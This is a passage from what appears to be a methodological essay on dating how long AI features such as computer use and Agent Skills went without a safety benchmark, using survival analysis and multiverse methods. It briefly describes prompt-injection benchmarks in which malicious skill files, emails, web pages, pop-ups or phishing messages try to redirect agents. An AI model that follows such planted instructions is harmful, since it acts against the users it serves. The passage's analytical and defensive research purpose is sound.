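If AgentDojo counts as the benchmark, testing was ready more than a year before the feature. AgentDojo hides its instructions in emails, web pages and other data. Schmotz and colleagues give a good reason not to count it, which is that many defenses against hidden instructions teach the model that data should never contain any, while a skill file consists entirely of instructions. The agent has to work out which of them are bad, and a test built around data can't measure whether it does.

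*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the earliest date after the launch, but it is a survey of security flaws in skills, not a test for agents. Schmotz and colleagues had also described the attack in a 2025 paper, at most 76 days after the beta opened, but that paper would count only under a rule that accepts a single attack. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) covers attacks on agents through skills and cites Skill-Inject as earlier work. *MalSkillBench* (2026) contains 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and is better suited to testing the scanners that look for malicious skills than the agents that use skills. Its claim to be first applies only to benchmarks whose researchers confirmed the malicious skills by running them.

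Every candidate benchmark except AgentDojo has a positive lag when measured from the beta and a negative lag when measured from general availability. For Agent Skills, the choice of benchmark changes the lag by several months, but only the choice of launch date changes its sign.

### Ranking five features by lag

People often care more about which features had the longest lags than about any single lag. The next table gives lags in days, using one benchmark for each feature and three launch rules. Computer use here means Anthropic's version. Its benchmark is RiOSWorld, chosen because it is the earliest desktop test with an exact date.

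| Feature | First announcement | First public access | General availability or widest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | 261 | 66 | −131 |
| Video generation | 137 to 167 | −161 to −131 | −161 to −131 |
| Speech | 164 | 86 | 30 |
| Computer use | 221 | 221 | −445 |
| Agent Skills | 133 | 133 | −174 |

Four of the five features change sign somewhere in their row. Only speech stays positive throughout, and it has the weakest match.

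The choice of dates also changes how the features rank by lag. Under the first rule, which counts from the first announcement, image input has the longest lag and Agent Skills probably has the shortest. Under the second, which counts from first public access, computer use has the longest lag and image input drops to fourth. Under the third, computer use has the shortest lag. The five features make ten pairs, and seven of those pairs switch order between the second rule and the third.

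The order reverses because the second and third columns differ by the time a developer took to get from first access to the final stage, which was 666 days for computer use, 307 for Agent Skills, 197 for image input, 56 for speech and zero for video. Features with long betas therefore rank lowest in the third column, even if their benchmarks took the longest to appear. A ranking based only on that column would mostly reflect how developers label their releases.

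The third column also mixes different kinds of events: the release of a finished model to developers for image input, a rollout to paying subscribers for speech, and the start of sales for Sora. OpenAI and Anthropic don't use the same release stages, so a strict general-availability rule would leave some of these cells empty.

Changing a benchmark can also reorder the list. If CUAHarm replaces RiOSWorld, computer use has a lag of 282 days from its announcement and overtakes image input. If the 2023 version of ChatGPT's voice is used as the launch for speech, the lag from first public access is 395 days, the longest in that column.

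### Reporting every defensible result

Psychologists call this kind of analysis a multiverse analysis. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel pointed out that researchers make many small decisions before they run a statistical test, such as whom to exclude and how to sort people into groups. Several options are often reasonable, but a paper usually reports the result of only one combination. They proposed running the analysis under every reasonable combination and publishing all the results. They did this for published findings that linked women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political attitudes, and showed that the findings depended heavily on how the researchers had processed the data.

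Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a similar method in *Specification curve analysis* (2020). The analyst lists the reasonable versions of an analysis, computes the result of each, and plots the results in order of size, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. A reader can then see, for instance, whether all the negative results share a single choice. Finally, the analyst tests whether the results as a whole are stronger than chance would produce if there were no effect.

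The first two steps apply easily to the lag, but the last one doesn't, at least for a single feature, because the dates are not a random sample. Anthropic opened one computer use beta on one day, so there is no chance variation to test for.

Of the sixteen lags for computer use, eight are positive and eight are negative, and the median is 1.5 days. That median is the midpoint between BrowserART's lag from the Claude beta and CUAHarm's lag from ChatGPT agent, two figures about different products that happen to fall on either side of zero. It is therefore not evidence that safety benchmarks for computer use arrived almost exactly on time.

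Del Giudice and Gangestad warned in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021) that analysts tend to treat options as interchangeable when some are plainly worse than others or answer a different question. A poor option then counts as much as a good one, and enough poor options can hide a real result. They recommend varying a decision only when its options are equivalent or when nobody knows whether one is better.

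The computer use table shows the problem. Anthropic's finished tool reached Google Cloud on 20 August 2026, one day after its general availability on Anthropic's own API. This is a real launch date, so someone could add it as a fifth column. The column would add almost no new information, but all four of its lags are negative, so the share of positive lags would drop from 50% to 40% and the median would fall from 1.5 days to −57 days.

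The objection is strong against averages and counts but weaker against the full table, because readers who can see every lag with its dates can ignore a bad match or a duplicate column. They can't do that if they see only the median. The full table also makes it harder for an analyst to report only a flattering pair of dates.

Sorting the decisions in Del Giudice and Gangestad's way helps even more. Submission and announcement dates on arXiv are nearly equivalent, so it is fair to report both. It is uncertain whether RiOSWorld or CUAHarm is the better test of desktop agents, so it is fair to vary that too. But the beta and general availability dates of computer use give lags with different meanings. The beta date is used to find how long people used the feature without a dedicated test, and the general availability date is used to find whether a test existed when Anthropic called the feature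 finished.

Separating those questions makes the results much steadier. Measured from the Claude beta, the lags for the three desktop benchmarks are 221, 282 and 599 days, so people were using the computer use feature for at least seven months before any of these benchmarks existed. Measured from general availability, the lags are −445, −384 and −67 days, so all three benchmarks were out by the time Anthropic dropped the beta label. BrowserART, a partial match, is the only benchmark that came out before the beta, by 11 days.

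## Research prototypes that came before the product

Every lag so far starts from something a company did, such as announcing a feature or opening a beta. But most of these features existed as research before any company sold them. Researchers had programs clicking and typing in web browsers by the end of 2016, almost eight years before Anthropic launched computer use, so safety researchers could have started work before launch. How much earlier depends on which research project counts as the prototype and whether it worked well enough to be worth testing.

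### Computer control from 2016 to 2024

Some of this research produced working systems. The rest mostly produced environments, which are practice websites or computers with tasks and a way to score them. An environment can't harm anyone by itself, but researchers can use it to test systems that might cause harm.

On 5 December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, an early environment in which an agent looked at the pixels on a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, much as agents with computer use do now. Most of the platform was games, but OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes 80 browser tasks called Mini World of Bits, which ranged from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. OpenAI's own agents were mostly still learning to handle buttons, lists and sliders.

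*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) described this line of work and concluded that agents were still far behind people. Shi and colleagues presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference that opened in Sydney on 6 August 2017. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) addressed one reason for the gap. These agents learned by trial and error, and because one mistake can ruin an attempt to book a flight, an agent could practice for a long time without succeeding once.

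*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) started instead from GPT-3, a language model that could already read and write. The researchers trained it to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages by typing commands in a text-only browser, and then to write an answer with its sources. OpenAI called this working system a prototype. It couldn't process images of the screen or fill in forms.

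In 2023, researchers began testing how well language models could act on websites. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people doing tasks on real sites and built an agent to predict each step. A typical page had over a thousand items, so a small model picked the 50 most likely and a larger one chose among them by answering multiple-choice questions. The best version got 52% of individual steps right, but no version finished more than 7.1% of tasks, because a task took about seven steps and one wrong step made it fail.

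Mind2Web used saved copies of pages, so an agent couldn't try a different route from the one the person had taken. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) solved this with working websites that researchers can run on their own machines, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did the same for the whole desktop, using virtual machines, which are simulated computers that researchers can reset after each attempt.

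| Project | First public date | Type | What it offered | Best early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini World of Bits | 5 December 2016 | Environment | 80 small browser tasks | Agents far behind people |
| WebGPT | 17 December 2021 | Working system | Answers researched through a text-only browser | Preferred to people's answers 56% of the time |
| Mind2Web | June 2023 | Dataset with an agent | 2,350 recorded tasks from 137 websites | 7.1% of tasks |
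| WebArena | July 2023 | Environment | 812 tasks on working websites | 14.41% of tasks (people 78.24%) |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | Environment | 369 tasks on a real desktop | 12.24% of tasks (people 72.36%) |

The agent that scored 12.24% on OSWorld read a text description of the screen. Agents that worked from screenshots alone, as Anthropic's product did six months later, scored at most 5.8%.

### Image chat

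General-purpose image chat had a shorter history. DeepMind published Flamingo in April 2022, about 17 months before OpenAI began giving ChatGPT subscribers image input. Flamingo could answer questions about a picture after seeing a few examples, but DeepMind didn't release the model, so outsiders couldn't attack it. LLaVA, from researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft and Columbia, followed in April 2023. It could hold a conversation about a picture, and anyone could download it.

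Flamingo and LLaVA were both working systems. Flamingo showed safety researchers that models able to accept images were coming. With LLaVA, they had one to test five months before most people could send ChatGPT a picture. MM-SafetyBench, released in November 2023, relied mainly on open models like LLaVA.

### Splitting the lag in two

Let P be the date of the prototype. The lag is then the difference between two delays:

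L = (B − P) − (F − P)

The first bracket is the time from prototype to benchmark, and the second is the time from prototype to product. P cancels out, so choosing a different prototype changes the explanation for L but not its value.

Suppose a benchmark always appears 24 months after the prototype. One company turns its prototype into a product in 12 months, so the lag from launch to benchmark is 12 months. Another company takes 22 months to launch a later feature, so the lag is 2 months. The lag has fallen by ten months because the second company was slower to launch, although the safety researchers took just as long as before.

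Someone who looks only at the lag can also miss that safety research has sped up. If safety researchers cut their delay from 24 months to 18 while companies cut theirs from 12 to 6, the lag stays at 12 months.

### Environments that safety researchers inherit

Prototype research also makes safety benchmarks easier to build. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reuses OSWorld's method of setting up a virtual machine and describing each task in a file. It adds a step that introduces a threat partway through the task, such as a pop-up or a phishing email, and a check for whether the agent falls for it. The work took two months and about 1,440 hours.

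RiOSWorld came out 221 days after the Claude beta, and building it accounts for less than a third of that lag. The rest must have other causes, such as running the experiments, writing the paper or starting work some time after the beta.

*OSGuard* reuses even more of OSWorld, keeping both its instructions and its success checks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan created the dangers by adding things such as decoy files or protected settings. OS-BLIND also runs in OSWorld and can test agents built for it, according to *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*.

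The same thing happened with browsers. In their comparison of earlier work, Yang and colleagues list SafeArena, ST-WebAgentBench and WASP as running on BrowserGym, a shared framework for testing browser agents. They list Mind2Web as the platform for the EIA attack of September 2024. Deng and colleagues had published Mind2Web about 15 months earlier to help people build better agents.

A short lag may therefore be due more to the environments safety researchers inherited than to how fast they worked. A feature with no ready-made environment would probably have a longer lag, even if the same people worked just as hard on its benchmark.

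This is a reason to be careful about giving credit, but not to adjust L. An early benchmark serves users equally well whether it came early because OSWorld existed or because its builders worked long hours.

Having an existing environment to build on also isn't enough to make a safety benchmark appear quickly. OSWorld was public about six months before the Claude beta, but RiOSWorld didn't appear until 13 to 14 months after OSWorld. One possible reason is that the agents were too weak for safety tests to be interesting. Yang and colleagues had to make some of the dangers in their tests easier to trigger because agents still did poorly on OSWorld. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used only tasks that their agent could already finish, so that a failure would reflect poor judgment rather than a lack of skill. The best agent in April 2024 could finish only about 45 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, so they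 would have had few to choose from then.

### Where the clock should start

The case for measuring the lag from the prototype is that the risk was already foreseeable. At first, though, people mainly foresaw the benefits. When OpenAI released Universe, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever thought the browser tasks could inspire an AI that does useful everyday chores.

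The warnings came later, but still well before the products. In December 2021, Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. They considered WebGPT very low-risk because it could only search and follow links. But they argued that as models became more capable, developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving the models web access.

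In June 2023, Deng and colleagues gave more specific warnings about payments, the spread of false information and bots defeating CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep them out), and urged security researchers to develop protections in advance. Two years later, RiOSWorld included tasks on CAPTCHAs and false information. Since researchers could already list these dangers in 2023, it seems too generous to measure the lag from October 2024.

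The main objection to measuring the lag from a research prototype is hindsight. Universe had more than a thousand environments, most of them games, and nobody in 2016 could be sure which would lead to a product. An analyst who works backward from products sees only the prototypes that succeeded, but safety researchers at the time would have had to build tests for the failures too.

A benchmark written for the agents of 2016 would also have been of little use by 2024. Testing whether an agent refuses malicious requests makes sense for Claude, but not for a program that has only learned to move a slider.

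Measuring the lag from the launch avoids these problems because the start date depends on when users were exposed to the feature. Nobody lost money or files to an agent confined to OSWorld's virtual machines, but from 22 October 2024 people could let Claude operate their own computers. The launch is clearly the right start date for measuring how long users went without a safety benchmark. However, it ignores how much warning safety researchers had, so it treats a feature that follows ten years of public research the same as one that comes as a complete surprise.

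A compromise is to start at the first prototype that worked well enough to do harm. This excludes toy agents without leaving the start date entirely to companies. It also fits the findings of Xie and colleagues, who observed no harmful behavior in their experiments in April 2024 and attributed this to the agents' limited abilities. A safety benchmark built that month might mostly have recorded agents failing to do anything.

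### How well is well enough

The compromise requires a way of telling when a system has become good enough to be dangerous, and the obvious candidate is its success rate on ordinary tasks. OSWorld is the natural test for computer use. These are the best scores that developers and researchers had published by early 2025:

| Date | Best published OSWorld score | Share of the human score | Days until RiOSWorld |
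|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.24% | 17% | 396 to 425 |
| 10 October 2024 | 20.58% | 28% | 233 |
| 22 October 2024 | 22.0% | 30% | 221 |
| 23 January 2025 | 38.1% | 53% | 128 |

The 20.58% is from *Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024), which presents a research system that read a text description of the screen as well as screenshots. Anthropic reported the 22.0% when it launched computer use, from runs in which Claude could take more steps than in those that scored 14.9%. The 38.1% is from OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which describes the model that ran Operator.

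If a score of 10% is enough to do harm, the lag starts in April 2024, and RiOSWorld came over a year later. If the threshold is 20%, the lag starts on 10 October 2024, when Agent S passed that score. No product had done so yet, but Anthropic launched computer use only 12 days later. At 30%, the lag starts with the launch of Operator in January 2025, because OpenAI published its score the same day. Both companies must have had working versions earlier, but outsiders couldn't know how good they were. For computer use, either of the higher thresholds therefore gives a start date within two weeks of a product launch.

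Average success is also a crude guide to harm, because an agent's success varies with the task and the wording, and someone with bad intentions would pick the tasks that work and word the request carefully. OpenAI found that its model created a shopping list in a to-do app 10 times out of 10, but found a suitable townhouse only 3 times out of 10. It found a concert hall 3 times out of 10 with a loosely worded request and 8 times out of 10 with a more detailed one.

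The OSWorld results vary in the same way. In one setup, GPT-4o completed 11.21% of all tasks but 41.67% of those that used the operating system's own tools, such as the terminal and file manager. (Xie and colleagues must have added this result after the first version of their paper, since OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May 2024.) A threshold of 30% applied to these tasks alone might well have put the start of the lag in 2024, before Operator existed.

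An attacker can also try again. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 12%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 72%. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, which overstates the risk here, because an agent that doesn't know how to do something will usually fail every time. Still, a low average success rate doesn't rule out misuse.

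An agent with a low success rate may even be more likely to cause accidents. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts and found that more than three-quarters involved inaccurate clicks, which sometimes opened unrelated programs. On a real computer, such an agent could delete the wrong file long before it was capable of useful work. They saw no such damage, but acknowledged that their scoring barely accounted for it.

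Ideally, the threshold would use success at harmful tasks. But measuring that requires a safety benchmark, and the analysis is meant to measure how long that benchmark took to arrive. An analyst who waited for its results could never identify a prototype as dangerous before the benchmark existed. Ordinary success rates are a poor substitute, but they are available earlier.

### Too many forerunners

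Computer control has at least five candidates for the prototype, and one of them has two dates. The next table uses the Claude beta as the launch and RiOSWorld as the benchmark.

| Choice of P | Days from prototype to product | Days from prototype to benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Universe release, 5 December 2016 | 2,878 | 3,099 |
| World of Bits at ICML, 6 August 2017 | 2,634 | 2,855 |
| WebGPT, 17 December 2021 | 1,040 | 1,261 |
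| Mind2Web, June 2023 | 480 to 509 | 701 to 730 |
| WebArena, July 2023 | 449 to 479 | 670 to 700 |
| OSWorld, April 2024 | 175 to 204 | 396 to 425 |

The lag is 221 days in every row. But a critic of safety research can count from Universe and say the field took eight and a half years to produce a desktop benchmark, while a defender can count from OSWorld and say it took just over a year.

Other prototypes could be added to this list. Facebook's AI researchers published a language model with search access about six months before WebGPT, and Deng and colleagues cite CoScripter, a 2008 tool for automating web tasks. Each prototype had predecessors, so which one counts as the first depends mostly on how far back someone looks.

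One way to narrow the list is to keep only the prototypes that developers built on, which they occasionally disclose. In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, Casey Chu of OpenAI traces ChatGPT agent back to about 2017 and says that its computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2", which is unusually direct evidence of a link between a prototype and a product.

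But the two projects seem to share a goal more than a design. ChatGPT agent started from a large pretrained model, while the early agents learned from scratch, and Chu guesses that its training used something like 100,000 times as much computing power. A rule based on developers' memories would also give a start date only to products whose makers talk about their history.

Choosing the prototype freely is most dangerous when an analyst compares features. MM-SafetyBench appeared about 19 months after Flamingo, and RiOSWorld appeared 13 to 14 months after OSWorld, so safety researchers seem to have responded faster to computer use than to image chat. If WebArena replaces OSWorld, the second lag becomes 22 to 23 months and they seem to have responded more slowly. If LLaVA replaces Flamingo, the first lag falls to about seven months, and they seem slower on computer use with either environment.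 These comparisons also measure one lag from a working system (Flamingo or LLaVA) and the other from an environment (OSWorld or WebArena), which is itself a mistake.

### A threshold fixed in advance

The best protection against bias in choosing the prototype date, P, is to write down a rule for it before looking up any benchmark dates. A workable rule sets P as the day someone first publicly reports a system that uses the same controls as the feature and reaches a quarter of the human score on a named public test. The quarter is arbitrary, but a share of the human score carries over between tests better than a fixed percentage does, since some tests are harder for people too.

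On OSWorld, a quarter of the human score is about 18%. The agents of April 2024 scored below that, and Agent S passed it on 10 October 2024 with 20.58%. That was 12 days before the Claude beta and 233 days before RiOSWorld, so the lag from the beta to RiOSWorld is 233 − 12 = 221 days. If the rule accepts only agents that work from screenshots alone, the prototype date P moves to 22 October, when Anthropic reported Claude's 22.0%. That is also the launch date F, so the delay from prototype to product is zero and the lag from product to benchmark equals the time from prototype to benchmark.

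Raising the threshold to half the human score, about 36%, moves P to 23 January 2025, when OpenAI reported 38.1%. The identity still works:

L = 128 − (−93) = 221

The −93 means Anthropic released computer use 93 days before anyone had published a system half as successful as a person. Reporting results for both thresholds seems sensible, because people who worry about accidents will want a lower threshold than people who worry about skilled misuse.

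The rule also has to specify the test conditions. Claude scored 14.9% in the runs with fewer steps, which is below even the lower threshold of 18%. An analyst who accepted only screenshots and the shorter runs would therefore get a later P.

A threshold also can't be crossed before its test exists, so OSWorld can't give a P earlier than April 2024. If a feature has no public test with a human score, its P is unknown, and the analyst should say so rather than take a date from a famous paper.

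The date of the first suitable environment should have its own column next to P. For computer use, that date is April 2024, 175 to 204 days before the beta. By then safety researchers had a desktop environment they could adapt, whether or not any agent was yet capable enough to be dangerous in it.

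## Testing a claim that the lag has shrunk

A claim that the lag has shrunk compares features from at least two periods. An analyst can fix every rule for launches, benchmarks, matches and prototypes in advance and still find a decline that never happened, mainly because a feature launched this year has had less time to get a benchmark than one launched in 2023.

### How unfinished cases create a false decline

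Suppose the distribution of lags never changes, with one third of features getting their first benchmark 2 months after launch, one third after 8 months and one third after 20 months. An analyst looks today at features launched 24, 12 and 6 months ago, and averages the lags of those that already have a benchmark.

| Launched | Lags visible today | Lags not yet visible | Average of visible lags | Share with a benchmark within 6 months |
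|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months ago | 2, 8 and 20 months | None | 10 months | One third |
| 12 months ago | 2 and 8 months | 20 months | 5 months | One third |
| 6 months ago | 2 months | 8 and 20 months | 2 months | One third |

The average lag drops from 10 months to 5 and then to 2 only because the analyst has had less time to observe the newer groups. Their longer lags are missing from the averages because those benchmarks don't exist yet.

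Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how long a disease takes to cause symptoms. Early in an outbreak, the patients they know about are mostly those who fell ill quickly. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, distinguish two versions of this problem. In right censoring, researchers know that someone caught the disease and are still waiting for symptoms. In right truncation, they don't know about the person until symptoms appear. Leaving out the censored cases makes the delay look too short, just as truncation does.

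The way an analyst finds features determines whether the data can include those that still lack a benchmark. An analyst who lists features from developers' release notes will know which ones have no benchmark yet and can keep them in the data. Someone who finds features by reading benchmark papers will miss them, because those papers only cover features that already have a benchmark.

A data series from computer security may have this problem. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) replots data from the Zero Day Clock, a public record of how long it takes for an exploit to appear after someone discloses a software flaw. The median fell from 771 days for 2018 to 0 days for 2025 and 2026. But the data include only flaws that already have an exploit, 3,549 in all. A flaw disclosed in January 2026 that takes 771 days to get an exploit won't enter the data until 2028. Attackers may well have become much faster,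 but nobody can tell how much faster until exploits for recent flaws have had as long to appear as exploits for flaws from 2018.

Time under observation matters for AI benchmarks too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the two most consistent predictors of saturation, the point at which the best models do too well to be told apart by their scores.

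### Giving every group the same amount of time

The simplest fix is to measure the share of features that got a benchmark within a fixed period after launch, using only features that launched at least that long ago. The last column of the table shows this share for a 6-month period. It is one third in every group, which correctly shows no change.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) took this approach to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw. Its data covered flaws of very different ages, so the researchers set a window of 12 months from each flaw's publication and kept only flaws they had observed throughout it. They chose 12 months because it was the only window length their data sources had in common.

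A fixed window also works well with negative lags, since a benchmark that came out before the launch counts as falling within the window. But it misses changes in lags that stay longer than the window. If all the 20-month lags fell to 10 months, the share within 6 months would still be one third. The share within 12 months would rise from two thirds to 100%, so it makes sense to report both shares. With the 12-month window, though, an analyst collecting data in December 2026 would have to leave out every feature launched in the past year.

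### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

The Kaplan-Meier estimator, used in medical research, can include features that don't have a benchmark yet, counting each for as long as it was observed. In medicine, it normally gives the share of patients still alive at each point after a diagnosis. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that the method splits time into intervals and multiplies together the chances of surviving each one. When the method is applied to the lag, a feature "survives" for as long as it has no benchmark.

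Take three features from each of the groups in the table, nine in all:

1. At 2 months, all nine are under observation and three get a benchmark. The share still waiting is 6/9, or 2/3.
2. At 6 months, the two waiting features in the newest group leave the calculation, because nobody knows yet what will happen to them. The share doesn't change.
3. At 8 months, four features remain and two get a benchmark. Half of them are still waiting, so the share becomes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.
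4. At 12 months, the waiting feature in the middle group leaves. The share stays at 1/3.
5. At 20 months, the one remaining feature gets its benchmark, and the share falls to 0.

In symbols, the share still waiting after time t is

S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all times tⱼ up to t at which a benchmark appears

Here nⱼ is the number of features still waiting for a benchmark and under observation just before tⱼ, and dⱼ is the number that get one at tⱼ.

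The result matches the true pattern exactly. To get the average lag, the analyst multiplies the length of each interval by the share of features still without a benchmark during it, then adds the products: 2 × 1 + 6 × 2/3 + 12 × 1/3 = 10 months. Averaging only the six visible lags would give 7 months.

Real data won't fit this neatly. The last step here depends on a single feature. Clark and colleagues warn that estimates near the end of the curve are often too uncertain to interpret, and they suggest cutting the plot off before that point.

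An analyst looking for a decline should draw a separate curve for each period, because using a single curve means assuming that old and new features have the same lags. Analysts usually compare the curves with the logrank test. Each time a benchmark appears, the test calculates how many benchmarks would be expected in each group if the groups didn't differ. In the example, the expected and actual totals are both 3, 2 and 1, from the oldest group to the newest, so the test finds no difference.

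The method requires that unfinished cases be as likely to get a benchmark later as the cases still under observation. *Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020) notes that the time to the event and the time of censoring are independent if people enter a study at random and observation ends for everyone on one date. Collecting all the data on one day comes close to this. Discontinued products are more of a problem, because researchers have little reason to build a test for something nobody can use. OpenAI closed Operator within months, for example, so treating it as an ordinary unfinished case would be a mistake. Continuing to track the capability in ChatGPT agent mostly avoids the problem.

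Negative lags are harder to handle with the curve than with a fixed window. The curve starts at the launch, so an earlier benchmark has to count as arriving on launch day, which hides how early it was.

Leaving out features that are still in beta causes an error in the opposite direction. It removes some of the most negative lags, which makes recent features look slower to get a benchmark than they are. For example, Anthropic's computer use had no general availability date on 1 June 2026, but RiOSWorld had already been out for 366 days. The lag from general availability therefore had to be below −366 days, and it ended up at −445.

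### Which year a lag belongs to

A lag that starts in one year and ends in another could be counted in either year. This choice arises in *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which measures the time between a closed model passing a certain score and an open model doing the same. DeepSeek R1 took 4.3 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out in September 2024, so that lag ended in 2025.

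*How far behind are open models?* assigns each gap to the date it closed, so every gap in the record is complete. It argues that this allows a fair comparison between today and earlier periods.

Charniga and colleagues instead recommend grouping delays by the event that starts them. When infections are rising quickly, many people who fall ill today were infected recently, so short delays are too common among them.

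A boom in launches would have the same effect on the lag. If every lag is 2, 8 or 20 months, this month's benchmarks belong to features launched 2, 8 and 20 months ago. With a steady number of launches, the average is 10 months. If launches double every six months, there are eight features from 2 months ago for every four from 8 months ago and one from 20 months ago. The average becomes

(8 × 2 + 4 × 8 + 1 × 20) / 13 ≈ 5.2 months

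The average would therefore fall by almost half once launches began to double, even though no feature got its benchmark sooner. Grouping by launch date avoids this, as long as every group has had the same amount of time for benchmarks to appear.

### More benchmarks, shorter waits

The actual lag can also shrink without any researcher working faster. If suitable benchmarks for a feature appear at random, at an average rate of r per month, the expected wait for the first one is 1/r months. When r is 0.25, the expected wait is 4 months. If the number of teams doubles, with each working at the same speed as before, and r rises to 0.5, the expected wait falls to 2 months.

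Equal observation time doesn't remove this effect. The chance of at least one benchmark within t months is

1 − e^(−rt)

If benchmarks appear at random at an average rate r, doubling r from 0.25 to 0.5 a month raises the chance that at least one appears within 6 months of a launch from 78% to 95%. Measuring the lag to the third benchmark doesn't remove the effect of the higher rate either, since the expected wait of 3/r falls from 12 months to 6.

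The formula is too simple because no team can publish a benchmark the moment a feature launches. If every team needs at least three months, the expected wait is 3 + 1/r months, and doubling r from 0.25 to 0.5 per month cuts it from 7 months to 5. The volume effect is then smaller, but it still looks like a faster response.

*How far behind are open models?* describes a related bias. The first model to pass a certain score tends to have been lucky, and the side with more models in the test has more chances of a lucky score. Similarly, the first of forty benchmarks is likely to appear earlier than the first of two.

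Li and colleagues count agent-safety benchmarks for early 2026 and 2023, but r is a rate per feature, and developers are launching new features too. If benchmarks and features both double, r stays the same. An analyst should therefore report benchmarks per feature for each period, perhaps using yearly counts from a catalogue such as AISafetyBenchExplorer.

An earlier benchmark helps users even if the volume effect explains why it came earlier. But to show that researchers have become faster, an analyst would need to know how long individual teams took from starting work to releasing their benchmarks. Yang and colleagues spent two months building RiOSWorld, but one such figure can't show a trend.

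### How date rules change a trend

Two large studies found that the models tested in AI research papers have become more out of date. One measured the capability gap between the tested models and the best available, and the other measured the tested models' age. Neither measured the time between a feature and its benchmark, so the results neither support nor contradict a claim about benchmarks, but they do show how much the rule for choosing dates can change a trend.

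*Frontier Lag* compares the best model in each paper with the best model available when the researchers ran their tests. This requires the date of the tests, but only 18.4% of the full texts state one. The share is 28% in medicine and 5% in coding. For the other papers, the audit assumes that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. It then tries other assumptions:

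| Assumed days from testing to publication | Median gap, in index points | Growth per year, in index points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The gap grows under every assumption, and when two other measures of capability replace the index, but its size varies almost fourfold. An earlier test date makes it smaller because the best models were weaker then. The one-year assumption can't hold for many papers because the model didn't exist yet, so the audit had to move 5,359 of them to the model's release day, when the model was probably closer to the best available.

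The median gap is only 3.52 points for the 746 papers that state a test date and use a model with an index score. This is close to the 3.83 points under the one-year assumption, so researchers may typically run their tests much more than 180 days before publishing. However, papers that state their dates could differ in other ways, such as coming from medicine more often.

Each of these checks applies the same delay to every year. If the time between testing and publication has grown since 2023, a fixed delay makes the recent gaps too large and exaggerates their growth. Anyone who has to guess missing dates for the feature lag should also try delays that vary by year.

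*Frontier Lag* also measured how far a tested model trailed a stronger one from the same family, counting only pairs released within 90 days of each other. Most of the papers it used involved GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with dates exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 is a day earlier, which puts the pair outside the limit. Moving that date by one day lowers the median gap from 12.63 points to 8.54.

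For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research 2023 to 2026*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 medical papers, of which 5,775 named a model they could date. For each of these, they counted the quarters from the release of the newest model it named to the paper's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in mid-2026.

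Some of this increase would have happened even if researchers had kept testing the same models, because a discontinued model gets one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore compared the real papers with a hypothetical set in which each model family kept its 2023 share of the papers and only the age of the models within each family changed.

The lag in this imaginary literature grows by 0.753 quarters per quarter, not by a full quarter, because some families kept getting new versions. The real lag grew by 0.329. The share of the aging that researchers offset by moving to newer models is

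1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 56%

That result also depends on how the researchers dated each model. When a paper named a family that had several releases, they used the most recent one available at publication, which gives the shortest possible lag. Using the family's earliest release for the same papers roughly doubled the growth, from 0.329 to 0.673 quarters per quarter.

When a developer relaunches a feature, an analyst measuring the lag must similarly choose whether to date the feature from its first release or its latest. Switching from the first to the latest partway through the data could create an apparent decline in the lag or hide a real one.

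Bin Tareaf and colleagues also found that the choice of what to study can look like slowness. Randomized trials, which take a long time to run, tested models 4.62 quarters older than a comparison group of other studies did. But among papers on models that were still getting new versions, trials were no further behind than other studies. They had mainly been more likely to test a discontinued model. (Only 22 trials tested a current one, so a small effect of slowness is still possible.)

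A change in the mix of features can mislead in the same way. Suppose benchmarks for browser tools always take 3 months and benchmarks for speech always take 12. If browser tools make up half of the features in the first period and five-sixths in the second, the average lag falls from 7.5 months to 4.5, even though neither kind of feature got its benchmark any sooner. To avoid this, the analyst can compare each kind of feature separately or hold the mix fixed, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did with model families.

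### Calendar, generational and system distance

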